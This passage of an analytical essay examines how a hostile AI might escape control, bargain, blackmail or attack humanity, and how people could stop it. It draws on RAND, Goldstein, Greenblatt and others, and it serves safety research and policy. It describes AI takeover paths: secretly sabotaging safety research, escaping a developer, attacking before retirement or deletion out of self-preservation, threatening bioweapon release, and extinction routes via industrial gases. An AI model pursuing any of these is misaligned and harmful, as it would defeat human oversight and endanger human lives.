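The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion has a fast part, which can damage electronics, and a slow part, which can overload long power lines. Solar storms have an effect similar to the slow part, and one in March 1989 left about six million people in Quebec without electricity for about nine hours. Planned Obsolescence lists such storms among the dangers a self-sufficient AI would have to guard against.

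The pulse's effect on modern computers is uncertain. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who reviewed the evidence for *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), explains that long cables collect more energy from the pulse and that walls weaken it. A windowless building with metal cladding reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside. Many electronic devices also have some protection against static electricity, which would help, though it is hard to predict how much.

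Large data centres often have thick walls and few windows, so their computers might survive an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) that badly damaged the grid outside. The data centres would then run on diesel for a few days. People would lose water pumps, refrigeration and most communications, and many could go hungry if repairs took months. Either side would therefore endanger its own electricity supply by using EMP against the other.

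### RAND's options for stopping a rogue AI

Vermeer considered an extreme emergency in which a rogue AI, one that has escaped human control, threatens a catastrophe and has spread around the world or is about to. He examined three responses that could work worldwide and that the United States could start quickly without help from other countries, and found none of them reliable.

EMP from nuclear explosions in space was the most destructive of the three. A worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of explosions, and no one could know beforehand how they would affect the AI. The damage to power and communications could leave people less able to fight whatever part of the AI survived. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concluded that EMP may not be viable, even against a threat to humanity's existence.

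A shutdown of the global internet would make it harder for an AI to copy itself or coordinate its copies. Vermeer found that the network has too many routes and owners for any one country to close it completely, and that a capable AI might find a way around a partial shutdown. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to organise its removal from every infected computer without using the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run power and water plants. The harm would depend on how long it lasted and how well countries had prepared.

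The third option was to release specialised AI tools. One type, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. The other, a hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thought these tools looked relatively more promising than EMP or a shutdown, but they are speculative, and a tool with enough freedom to win might itself escape control. A hunter/killer AI could openly use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power, and this advantage might make up for the limits of tighter human control. The tools would harm people less than the other two options, although programs that take over computers could interrupt services people depend on.

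Vermeer recommends planning with other countries before a crisis and putting most of the effort into prevention. His pessimism is well founded for the hard case he describes, in which the AI may be able to function without human maintainers. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Those measures would be far more useful against an AI that still needed people, because its opponents could also refuse to repair what they had switched off.

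People trying to stop a hostile AI would first have to know which computers to switch off. Current AI models already run in several data centres at once, as Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes, and an AI trying to avoid shutdown could copy itself to others. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior American officials found they had to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response. A government that blamed a foreign state might attack the wrong target and leave the AI running.

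### People and machines compared

The table compares the effects on people and machines. Its recovery times are rough and assume that enough trained people survive to do the repairs.

| Danger | Effect on people | Effect on machines | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Could infect most of the world and kill billions | No direct damage, but breakdowns follow if staff die or stay away | Months for essential services, and possibly more than a century for the population |
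| Chemicals | Usually kill up to thousands of people near each release | Little damage away from the site, but some industries lose supplies | Days to months for the area, and years for a destroyed plant |
| Nuclear weapons | Could kill hundreds of millions directly and billions through hunger | Destroy nearby sites and cut power and supplies over wide areas | Around a decade for the climate after a very large war, and longer for industry |
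| EMP | Little direct harm, but many deaths if power stays off | May damage grids badly, with uncertain effects on computers indoors | Days if equipment only needs restarting, and years if many transformers fail |
| Grid failure | Stops water and heating within days and threatens famine if it lasts | Stops most computers within days without damaging them | Hours to weeks for an ordinary blackout, and years after widespread damage |

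The assumption about trained people matters most for pathogens. An undamaged grid with no engineers could take longer to restart than a damaged one with full repair crews. An epidemic that killed most of the specialists might leave the machines intact but useless to an AI without robots.

People can survive without electricity for longer than a computer can run without it. They can burn wood, draw water by hand and eat stored grain, although cities could not support their present populations this way. But a long blackout would not necessarily destroy an AI, because its files can remain on a disk for years and run again unchanged once someone restores the power.

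## Threats, bargaining and the timing of an attack

A hostile AI could harm people by attacking what they need to live, and people could harm the AI by cutting off its electricity and spare parts. War would harm both sides, so both might prefer a settlement. Political scientists study such choices with the bargaining model of war, which helps show what people would lose by being vulnerable even if the two sides never fought.

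### The bargaining model

Wars destroy lives and property that both sides could have kept if they had agreed on the outcome beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders would ever fight. In his simplest example, two people can share $100 if they agree how to divide it, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each (0.5 × $100 − $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

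The same reasoning applies to a dispute between humans and an AI over something like the world's resources. Let p be the AI's chance of winning a war, and let c(AI) and c(human) be the damage war would do to each side, measured as shares of what is in dispute. War is worth p − c(AI) to the AI and 1 − p − c(human) to humans. Both sides prefer a deal to war if it gives the AI a share between p − c(AI) and p + c(human). The table gives three invented cases.

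| Case | p | c(AI) | c(human) | AI's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable humans | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Better-defended humans | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Vulnerable humans, but an AI that needs their labour | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.9 |

A deal is possible in all three cases, so vulnerability does not by itself cause war in this model, but it does worsen the terms for humans. Vulnerable humans keep between 10 and 50% of what is in dispute, while better-defended humans keep between 50 and 70%.

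Defences have a small drawback. The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their combined losses from fighting. When defences reduce humans' losses, the range shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, which leaves the two sides less room for error in finding a deal.

Fearon also assumes that the sides can divide what they are fighting over and that neither enjoys gambling. He thinks few national leaders have violated the second assumption, with Hitler as a possible exception. Nobody knows whether an AI would. An AI that considered any share below 95% worthless would fight in the first case in the table, because war would still be worth 0.5 to it and the best deal humans would accept would be worth nothing.

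In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied the bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours and the ability to plan strategically. His version replaces each side's separate cost of war with a single number, the share of resources that war destroys. If war destroys 20% of the resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total. A single number works well enough for two similar armies, but it cannot represent the unequal losses from a plague that kills people and spares machines. Fearon's separate costs are better suited to that case.

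Goldstein concludes that war between humans and AI is relatively likely because the two sides may lack the conditions that usually let enemies settle, such as a shared estimate of who would win and some reason to trust each other's promises.

### Disagreement about who would win

If both people in the $100 example are certain they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can give both that much. Similarly, suppose an AI puts its chance of winning at 0.9 while humans put it at 0.3. With the costs in the first row of the table, the AI wants a share of at least 0.8 and humans will concede at most 0.6.

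Goldstein gives many reasons to expect such disagreements. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, and scores on AI tests can't be converted into chances of victory. Biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on an AI, so experience from human wars is a poor guide. He also expects people to be overconfident. Someone who thinks of AI as a docile tool may put the human chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

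An AI could make the opposite mistake, for instance by overestimating how long its computers would run without human workers.

The two sides could in principle compare their evidence, but each has a reason to hide some of it. Fearon illustrates this with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians by explaining its plan, because the plan would then have been less likely to work. An AI with secret copies of itself or a secret pathogen would be in the same position, because anything it revealed to prove its strength would help people defend themselves.

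### Promises that a growing power would break

Even two sides that agree about everything may fight if one of them is growing stronger. Suppose an AI has a 0.4 chance of winning a war now and a 0.9 chance after one period, perhaps because many robots will be ready by then. The sides divide resources worth 1 in each of eleven periods, starting now. If they fight, the winner keeps all the resources from then on, and each side loses 0.1 in every remaining period because of the war.

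- **War now.** Humans win with a probability of 0.6, so war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a period to them, or 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 in total.
- **Peace.** At best, humans get everything in the first period, which is worth 1. After that the AI could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a period by fighting, so it will leave humans at most 0.2. Their total is at most 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.

Humans therefore have a reason to strike first, although both sides would prefer a lasting deal. If humans took 60% in every period and the AI 40%, humans would get 6.6 and the AI 4.4, compared with 5.5 and 3.3 from a war now. But humans can foresee that the AI would gain by breaking the deal once it had grown stronger, so they cannot trust it to keep the deal. This is called a commitment problem. Goldstein adds that the side growing stronger may anticipate the attack and strike even earlier.

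The danger depends on how far and how fast the AI's chances rise. If they rose only to 0.65, peace could be worth up to 1 + 0.45 × 10 = 5.5 to humans, the same as war. Measures that limit what a stronger AI could do to people would therefore give both humans and the AI less reason to strike first.

A slow rise is also safer than a sudden one. Suppose the AI's chance of winning a war went from 0.4 to 0.9 in ten equal steps. In the first period humans could take everything and still fight in the second, when war would be worth 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 to them. Waiting would be worth 5.5, the same as fighting immediately, and in later periods it would be worth slightly more than fighting. Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon reached the same general conclusion, that rational rivals may be able to bargain through a gradual shift.

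Goldstein expects AI progress to be less gradual than this, partly because some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew and partly because AI systems may speed up their own development. The evidence for sudden abilities is mixed, because other researchers found smoother progress when they scored the same kinds of task more finely. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, which the arithmetic supports even for people who expect an AI to become very powerful eventually.

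Improving human defences can create the same problem in reverse. If an AI had a 0.6 chance of winning now but only a 0.2 chance once new defences were ready, war now would be worth 5.5 to it. With the same costs, peace would be worth at most 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the AI would have a reason to attack before the defences were finished. It is therefore safest to build defences before any AI is strong enough to gain from such an attack.

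### Deals about power itself

Some of the most obvious things to negotiate over are hard to bargain about because they would change who wins a later war. Goldstein's examples are an off-switch and a right for AI systems to improve themselves. An AI that accepts a working off-switch gives up most of its power to resist the next demand, and humans who let an AI improve itself give up some of theirs. States have the same difficulty when they bargain over strategic high ground.

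Powell (2006) argued that disputes over a prize the sides cannot divide are really commitment problems rather than a separate cause of war. An off-switch is such a prize, because only one side can have the final say over it. Two rivals could draw lots for the prize and avoid fighting, but the loser would have to accept the result. An AI that lost a draw for control of its own off-switch would have a strong reason to reject the result.

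A first-strike advantage also makes peace harder to maintain. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose an AI would win 70% of the time if it attacked first and 40% of the time if humans did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of what is in dispute by fighting. The AI would attack unless it got a share of at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, while humans would concede at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so no deal would hold unless somebody could enforce it.

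Enemies who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep the peace by punishing each betrayal, but this fails if the first betrayal is final, as a takeover would be by definition. An attacker could also gain a large advantage from surprise if people noticed an epidemic too late.

Fearon doubts that an advantage from attacking first often causes war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet their countries had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages mainly narrow the range of possible deals and make other problems harder to solve. This is reassuring about states, which knew each other's armies well, but less reassuring about an AI whose best weapon might be one that nobody had seen.

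### Threatening to use a weapon

An AI may gain more by threatening to use a weapon of mass death than by using it. Suppose an AI and humans are in dispute over something worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses of 0.1 from fighting. The AI's share in a deal would then lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Now suppose the AI obtains a pathogen that would raise human losses to 0.4 without changing either side's chance of winning. Releasing it would gain the AI nothing, since war would still be worth only 0.4 to the AI, but humans would now concede up to 0.9 to avoid war.

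Rob Wiblin suggested to Andrew Snyder-Beattie on 80,000 Hours that an AI trying to avoid shutdown would be in a strong position if it announced that it had gone rogue and had biological weapons that could kill everyone. He called the idea speculative, and the AI would face several difficulties in carrying it out.

A hostile AI that threatened to use a weapon would need people to believe the weapon existed. Anyone can claim to be a rogue AI with a deadly virus, and governments would probably receive many such claims after the first one became public. A sample would be convincing, but it would also let laboratories start work on tests and vaccines. The threat would also end the AI's secrecy, and investigators would begin looking for its computers and helpers.

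People might also doubt that the AI would carry out the threat, especially if it still depended on human labour. It could make the threat more credible by arranging for an automatic release if its computers stopped, but then an ordinary power cut might set off an attack that neither side wanted.

Finally, the AI would have to convince people that giving in would make them safer. An AI that still had the pathogen could come back with a larger demand. It could offer to destroy its samples, but nobody could prove that it had not kept the design. Governments might refuse the first demand if they expected more to follow.

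These difficulties are smaller for a limited demand, such as leaving one data centre running for another month. A government might well agree while it looked for a way out. But if the AI is growing stronger, it may need time more than anything else, so a modest concession could do more harm than it seems to. Blackmail probably appeals most to an AI that people have already discovered, since it has little secrecy left to lose.

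Protective equipment would weaken the threat by making the attack less likely to work, as Snyder-Beattie pointed out.

### Restraint between unlike opponents

A state that releases a contagious disease can expect to suffer from it, which adds to its cost of war in the model. If a state had a 0.6 chance of winning but would lose 0.4 from an epidemic, war would be worth only 0.2 to it. A self-sufficient AI with the same chance of winning might lose just 0.05 and value the war at 0.55. The Soviet Union built such weapons despite the risk of infecting its own side, but that risk gave Soviet leaders a strong reason not to release them.

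An AI that depends on human workers has a similar reason for restraint, and would lose it as robots replaced those workers. This change might be hard to see, because companies would be automating power stations and factories for ordinary commercial reasons. Each step would make a worldwide epidemic slightly less harmful to the AI.

States have also refrained from using some weapons because their enemies could retaliate in kind. This is partly why the main powers in the Second World War did not use their large stocks of poison gas against one another on the battlefield. Goldstein argues that humans and AI may lack such shared limits. People could not retaliate against an AI with disease, and an AI may have no cities or civilians to protect.

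Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only for a side that thinks the other is at least 50% likely to show it too. Fearon thought that two states could easily solve this sort of problem by talking. Goldstein's reply, in effect, is that the states would already know the obvious limits, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and ordinary bombs.

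Limits do not have to be the same on both sides, though. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that rivals publish "price lists" of what an attacker would lose for each attack. People could announce in advance which group of data centres they would destroy if an AI attacked a particular city. The attacks in the Gulf in 2026 showed that such a threat is practical. But an AI with copies elsewhere would survive with less computing power, and people would lose the services those data centres provided.

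Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a clear border to respect. A border might help limit a war, but a territory with its own power stations and factories would also bring an AI closer to surviving without people, which would remove one of its main reasons not to attack.

### Striking early or waiting

An AI that expects to grow stronger usually has a reason to wait. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told 80,000 Hours that the most plausible path to takeover might be for people to give AI systems everything they need. The systems would behave well, cure diseases and build industry while secretly sabotaging research that might expose them. They would act against humans only if humans became an obstacle, and by then they might run the armies.

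Greenblatt also gave reasons for an AI to act early. Another AI with different goals might take over first. People might become alarmed and respond strongly, or might use AI systems to make safety research succeed. An AI might also be impatient. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a company could also replace a model with a newer one that does not share its goals.

A particular AI may be in decline even while AI in general becomes more powerful, because newer models will replace it. A model that expects to be retired in six months cannot count on robots built ten years from now to serve its goals unless its successors share them. Its best option may be to attack immediately, even with poor odds. Companies could weaken this motive to attack early by keeping retired models in storage, if the models believed that someone might run them again.

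Greenblatt sees some hope if AI systems have to choose between attacking while they are weak and doing useful safety work. People may then catch one attempting an attack, study what went wrong and persuade others of the danger. This would work well after a failed attempt to steal computing power, but it would be little comfort after an attempt to start an epidemic, because the first attempt could kill millions.

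### The gamble on rebuilding

A desperate AI might attack even if doing so would probably ruin it. Snyder-Beattie, who credited the idea to Greenblatt, told 80,000 Hours that an AI might gamble on "knocking down humanity with biological weapons in order to rebuild from the ashes". It would not have to kill everyone at once, because it could attack the survivors later.

In his own interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt described how this might work. An AI escapes from its developer, or runs its own programs on the developer's computers without permission. It builds a separate industrial base, then releases something that kills most people. This seems technically feasible to him even for AI systems only as capable as people, provided they are fast and extremely well coordinated. Large conspiracies are difficult for humans because recruits may betray them, whereas an AI could work with copies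 of itself.

He was much less sure what would happen next. He said that without robots or human helpers to run its base, the AI might "decay into ruin". People who suspected an AI of causing the epidemic might also destroy many of its robots while they still could.

An attack has to succeed at several stages. Suppose an AI had a 50% chance of killing or disabling most people, a 40% chance of keeping its base running afterwards and a 50% chance of rebuilding before the survivors or a breakdown stopped it. If each figure assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%. An AI with a 40% chance of taking over by waiting would be foolish to attack, but one that expected its developer to delete it next week might attack anyway.

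These numbers are invented, but the comparison suggests that the gamble would appeal mainly to an AI that is capable of preparing such an attack and has poor prospects if it waits. A system that people had treated as harmless until they decided to delete it could be in that position. Its attack could kill people even if it failed, as it would 90% of the time in this example.

In Greenblatt's scenario, the AI would also have to assemble its base before attacking, and people could notice the preparations. A less cautious AI might attack before it had enough robots, so the lack of them today makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule out an attempt.

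### If the AI is far stronger

The bargaining model is of little use to people facing an overwhelmingly powerful AI. Goldstein excludes such systems from his analysis and compares them to humans who step on anthills. In the model, the human share of any deal is at most 1 − p + c(AI), where p is the AI's chance of winning and c(AI) is the share of the resources it would lose by fighting. If p were 99% and c(AI) were 1%, humans could keep at most 2%.

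A small share might still be enough to live on. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 2% of it would be twice everything the world produces now. But people need specific resources, including land, and farming alone takes up about a third of the world's land. An AI that wanted that land for power stations might gain more by fighting for it than by leaving it to farmers. The deal would also have to last through the years before the economy had grown, when every share would be worth much less.

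Human vulnerability matters here mainly because it lets the AI win with less effort and loss. If killing people were slow, difficult and damaging to machines, even a very strong AI would have to concede more to them. But the period before an AI becomes that strong matters more, because people could presumably still negotiate with it or stop it then.

### Trade instead of war

Matthew Barnett, who has called Yudkowsky and Soares's predictions unfalsifiable, thinks that an AI with different goals would be more likely to negotiate with humans than to fight them. He accepts that rational rivals can go to war if they misjudge each other's strength, cannot trust each other's promises or want something that cannot be divided, but he sees no good reason to expect these problems between humans and advanced AI.

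An AI might solve the first problem by demonstrating its abilities, although the demonstration could be dangerous. It is harder to see how it would solve the second. In the example with eleven periods, everyone knows exactly how strong the AI is and will be, and humans still do better by attacking. Barnett's argument is more convincing if AI power grows slowly and many AI systems with different goals depend on the same laws to protect their own property.

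Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib began their proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) with a game in which humans and an AI each decide whether to attack or leave the other alone.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each receives a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each would receive if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein proposed giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that the two sides could trade. Each trade could be small, and a side that cheated would lose all later trades.

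In their game, a side gains 2,000 by attacking a peaceful opponent. If future trade were worth more than that to each side, each would do better to stay peaceful as long as the other did. Each would still do better to attack if the other attacked, so peace would require some trust.

The proposal would give an AI a lawful way to get some of what it wants, which it lacks if it can own nothing. Humans can also grant a right to property before a crisis. But the value of that right to an AI depends on what people have to sell. At present that includes most of the physical work that keeps computers running. Once robots could do that work cheaply, trade with humans might be worth less to an AI than the land and energy humans used, and the AI would become less restrained as it grew more powerful.

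Property rights would also let AI systems build up wealth, which they could use to buy computers, factories and human help. Limits on what they could own might slow this down, if courts could still enforce those limits. Trade is probably most useful for making early conflict less attractive while people work on more durable protection.

### An unknown attacker

All these calculations assume that each side knows who its opponent is. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants could not be sure who was attacking. Over four runs, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI or someone else.

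Many participants thought that the United States could not currently deal with such an attack. If AI agents spread as widely as in the scenario, an effective response might be nearly impossible. Participants wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could withstand more damage, and a detailed plan before any crisis.

Four runs of an exercise cannot show how real officials would behave. An epidemic also leaves different evidence from a cyberattack, and its source could take much longer to find. Governments and scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began. An AI that caused a similar outbreak might never face retaliation, so a threat to destroy its data centres would do little to deter it.

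An AI that wanted concessions would have to make demands, so people would know they had an opponent. But it could pretend to be a terrorist group or a foreign government. Officials might then spend weeks negotiating without realizing that their opponent was an AI, while it grew stronger.

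## From mass death to extinction

If bargaining failed, a hostile AI could kill billions of people without ending the human species. Killing the last 1% is a different task from killing the first 99%, because the survivors are those the attack missed or failed to kill, and by then they would know that something was killing everyone else.

### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They did not count societal collapse as extinction. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone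 using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, but not whether it would want to.

It found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads exploded over the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The asteroid comparison doesn't show that humanity would survive, since a smaller disaster could still cause extinction. But the conclusion is probably right, because in the worst war that Lili Xia and colleagues modelled, about a billion people still had food two years later.

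The team could not reach a conclusion about pathogens. Vermeer wrote that engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they infected and could spread quickly around the world. But some communities would cut themselves off, and an AI would have to find them and kill them in some other way, after losing the workers who maintained its computers.

Deliberate warming came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The team thought carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND called this "a true extinction threat" (quoted in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*,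 2025) but found it unclear what an AI would contribute. A determined government could in principle do the same without one.

Such a project would be very hard to hide. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned industrial gas, and a year later they traced much of it to eastern China. The extinction scenario needs at least 15,000 times that amount. But those emissions had been rising for about five years before the scientists published their finding. Nobody has a practical way to remove such gases from the air. The oceans would delay the worst of the heat by decades, which would give people time to shut the factories if they still had the power to. An AI's chips would be harder to cool on a hotter planet, but computers can tolerate temperatures that would kill a person.

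RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

1. the objective of causing it
2. control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
4. the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer thinks that an AI that lacked any one of the four would fail, but that developers could plausibly create one with all of them, perhaps by accident. The ability to operate without maintainers is the furthest from existing today.

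The need for extinction to be an explicit objective is more doubtful. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how a very capable AI might remake the Earth's environment for its own purposes and cause extinction out of indifference. RAND's finding that extinction would have to be intentional holds for the three scenarios it examined, in which killing is the purpose, but it does not apply to an AI whose factories gradually make the planet unlivable.

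RAND's failure to find a convincing scenario among the three it examined does not prove the hypothesis, although one such scenario would have disproved it. Because the hypothesis includes the word "conclusively", a pathogen that might or might not kill everyone would not disprove it either. RAND also examined its scenarios mostly one at a time, while acknowledging that a capable attacker would probably combine methods, so that no single method would have to be nearly perfect.

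### Why isolation matters more than lethality

Suppose an attack never reaches a share i of the N people alive, and kills a fraction f of the people it does reach. Then

survivors = N·[i + (1 − i)(1 − f)]

Inside the brackets, i represents the people the attack missed, and the rest represents those it reached but did not kill. The table uses a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Share never reached | Survivors if 99% of the rest die | If 99.99% die | If all die |
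|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 million | 820,000 | 0 |
| 0.001% | 82 million | 902,000 | 82,000 |
| 0.01% | 83 million | 1.6 million | 820,000 |
| 0.1% | 90 million | 9.0 million | 8.2 million |
| 1% | 163 million | 83 million | 82 million |

Vermeer gives the example of a disease that reaches everyone and kills 99.99% of them, which leaves about 820,000 people. If it misses just 0.1% of the population, about 9 million survive. If the disease killed everyone it reached, 8.2 million would still survive, whereas reaching the missing 0.1% would leave only 820,000. Once a weapon is extremely lethal, an attacker gains much more by reaching the people it has missed than by making it more lethal.

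Enough people could be out of reach to matter. New Zealand and Iceland together have about 0.07% of the world's population. When influenza spread across the Pacific in 1918, the governor of American Samoa closed its ports, and the territory recorded no influenza deaths. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. Several Pacific island countries kept COVID-19 out until 2022.

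These places had warning, though, and a disease that spread silently might arrive before anyone closed a port. The formula also uses a fixed i, but isolation may not last. An island that is safe this month may need fuel or medicine next year, and one infected sailor could end its protection. Distance would help even less against mirror bacteria if they spread through soil and wildlife, as some scientists fear, and would not help at all against a change in the atmosphere.

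The formula also leaves out how the survivors are distributed. People on an island that an attack missed still have their neighbours, farms and boats, while people who happened to resist a disease are scattered at random. If one person in 10,000 survived, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor on average, and a 37% chance of having none. A million people scattered this way might be in more danger of dying out than a few thousand on one well-supplied island.

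### The smallest population that could recover

Vermeer puts the minimum at a few thousand people. Other published figures range from about a hundred to tens of thousands, partly because they measure different things.

Some of the lowest and highest estimates of how many people a lasting population needs come from research on space travel. In 2002 the anthropologist John Moore estimated that 80 to 160 people could sustain themselves on a voyage of about 200 years, assuming a chosen crew of young adults who planned when to have children. In 2014 Cameron Smith, another anthropologist, recommended between 14,000 and 44,000 so that the travellers would keep most of humanity's genetic variety and could withstand a disaster on the way. Conservation biologists estimate how large a wild population must be to have a good chance of lasting for many generations. Lochran Traill and colleagues reviewed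 such estimates in 2007 and found a median of about 4,200 individuals across 212 species.

None of these cases closely resembles the aftermath of an attack. Survivors would not be a selected crew, and many would be too old to have children, but they would know far more than wild animals about farming, medicine and avoiding inbreeding. A few thousand people living together, with food and roughly equal numbers of men and women, would probably have a reasonable chance of avoiding extinction. Recovery would be slow. At 1% growth a year, 5,000 people would need more than 1,400 years to reach today's population.

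RAND warned that there could be a high risk of extinction even with enough survivors, because they would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world that has just had a nuclear war and cannot organise the deflection of an asteroid. Large asteroids are too rare for this to matter much. He cites odds of 1 in 120,000 that one more than a kilometre across will hit the Earth in the next century. An isolated group is more likely to die out from a failed harvest or a local epidemic. If there were many groups in different places, some of them would probably survive. For this reason, ÓhÉigeartaigh calls total extinction "a very high bar", even for several catastrophes at once.

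### If the attacker has unlimited time

All of this assumes that the attack ends. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a post by the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, objects that RAND studied the wrong event. People who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone in the territory. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German aircraft bombed Rotterdam in May 1940 and killed about 1,150 people. An AI could likewise take control by disabling enough of the resistance, and could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

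The comparison with Rotterdam is somewhat unfair to the Dutch, whose army had been fighting an invasion for four days. But the occupation that followed supports the Observatory's point that control makes killing easier. The German authorities and their helpers murdered about 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands, roughly three quarters of the community. They used registers, police and trains, and did not need a weapon that could reach everyone at once. Most of the other inhabitants survived, because the occupiers wanted their labour and had no plan to exterminate them.

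Survival after a takeover would therefore depend on what the AI wanted. The Observatory's argument does not settle that, because having time to kill everyone would not give the AI a reason to do so. If an AI in control had a 0.1% chance each year of deciding to kill everyone, extinction would be about 63% likely over 1,000 years. But if there were also a 0.1% chance each year that the AI lost control, through a breakdown or a rival, people would be as likely to outlast it as to die. The calculation also assumes that each year's chance is independent, whereas an AI with stable goals might decide once and never reconsider.

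A takeover is lasting by definition, so the Observatory can reply that the chance of escape is close to zero. This strengthens the argument but limits it to an AI that has already won. One reader complained that the post "moves the goalpost", since RAND had deliberately considered only techniques for killing everyone, and asked for a concrete strategy that the study had missed. The post gives none that would kill the last survivors. It argues in effect that nobody can list the options of something much cleverer than themselves, and concedes that this makes the dispute frustrating and speculative.

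RAND is largely right that killing everyone in one attack is very hard, and the Observatory is largely right that people who have permanently lost control have no guarantee of surviving. The disagreement matters in practice because Vermeer also argued that a highly uncertain risk of extinction does not justify halting AI development and giving up its benefits. If the danger is takeover, the difficulty of killing the last few thousand people does little to support his argument.

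### Whether an AI would pursue survivors

An AI might have a practical reason to hunt down any survivors. Nate Soares suggests in *But why would the AI kill us?* that they might build a competing superintelligence, and that killing them would be easier than monitoring them all indefinitely.

This reason applies much more strongly to some survivors than to others. A surviving country with universities and a working power grid might eventually build a rival AI, but fishing families on a remote atoll could not. Even a large group of engineers would struggle without the worldwide industry that makes advanced chips.

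The risk of extinction also depends on how strong the AI is. A weak AI that still has few robots is more vulnerable to sabotage by survivors than a stronger one would be, but it also has less equipment for finding them. A very strong AI could easily search the whole planet, but by then scattered survivors would hardly threaten it.

Such an AI might still kill them as a side effect of something else, such as blocking the sunlight. Letting sunlight reach the Earth would mean giving up only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the small size of this sacrifice is no reason to expect an AI to make it. For comparison, the same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77.18, which he does not give to anyone who asks.

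The analogy is a good argument against the idea that an AI would spare people merely because it had the resources to. It is less useful for predicting what an AI would do, because rich people do give money to causes they care about slightly, and an AI that cared slightly about human survival could also devote some resources to it. Nobody knows whether an AI would care even slightly. If it did, it might still keep only a few people alive, under conditions they would not choose.

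In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects a takeover by misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with people's, to kill large fractions of humanity, but he thinks literal extinction is unlikely. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He also doubts that the exact death toll should change what people do now, because on most views preventing a takeover is about as urgent whether it would kill a quarter of humanity or nine tenths.

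### What the probability estimates measure

Published estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of thousands, partly because they define the risk differently. Many are estimates of existential risk, which covers both extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A takeover that left everyone alive but powerless could count as such a loss.

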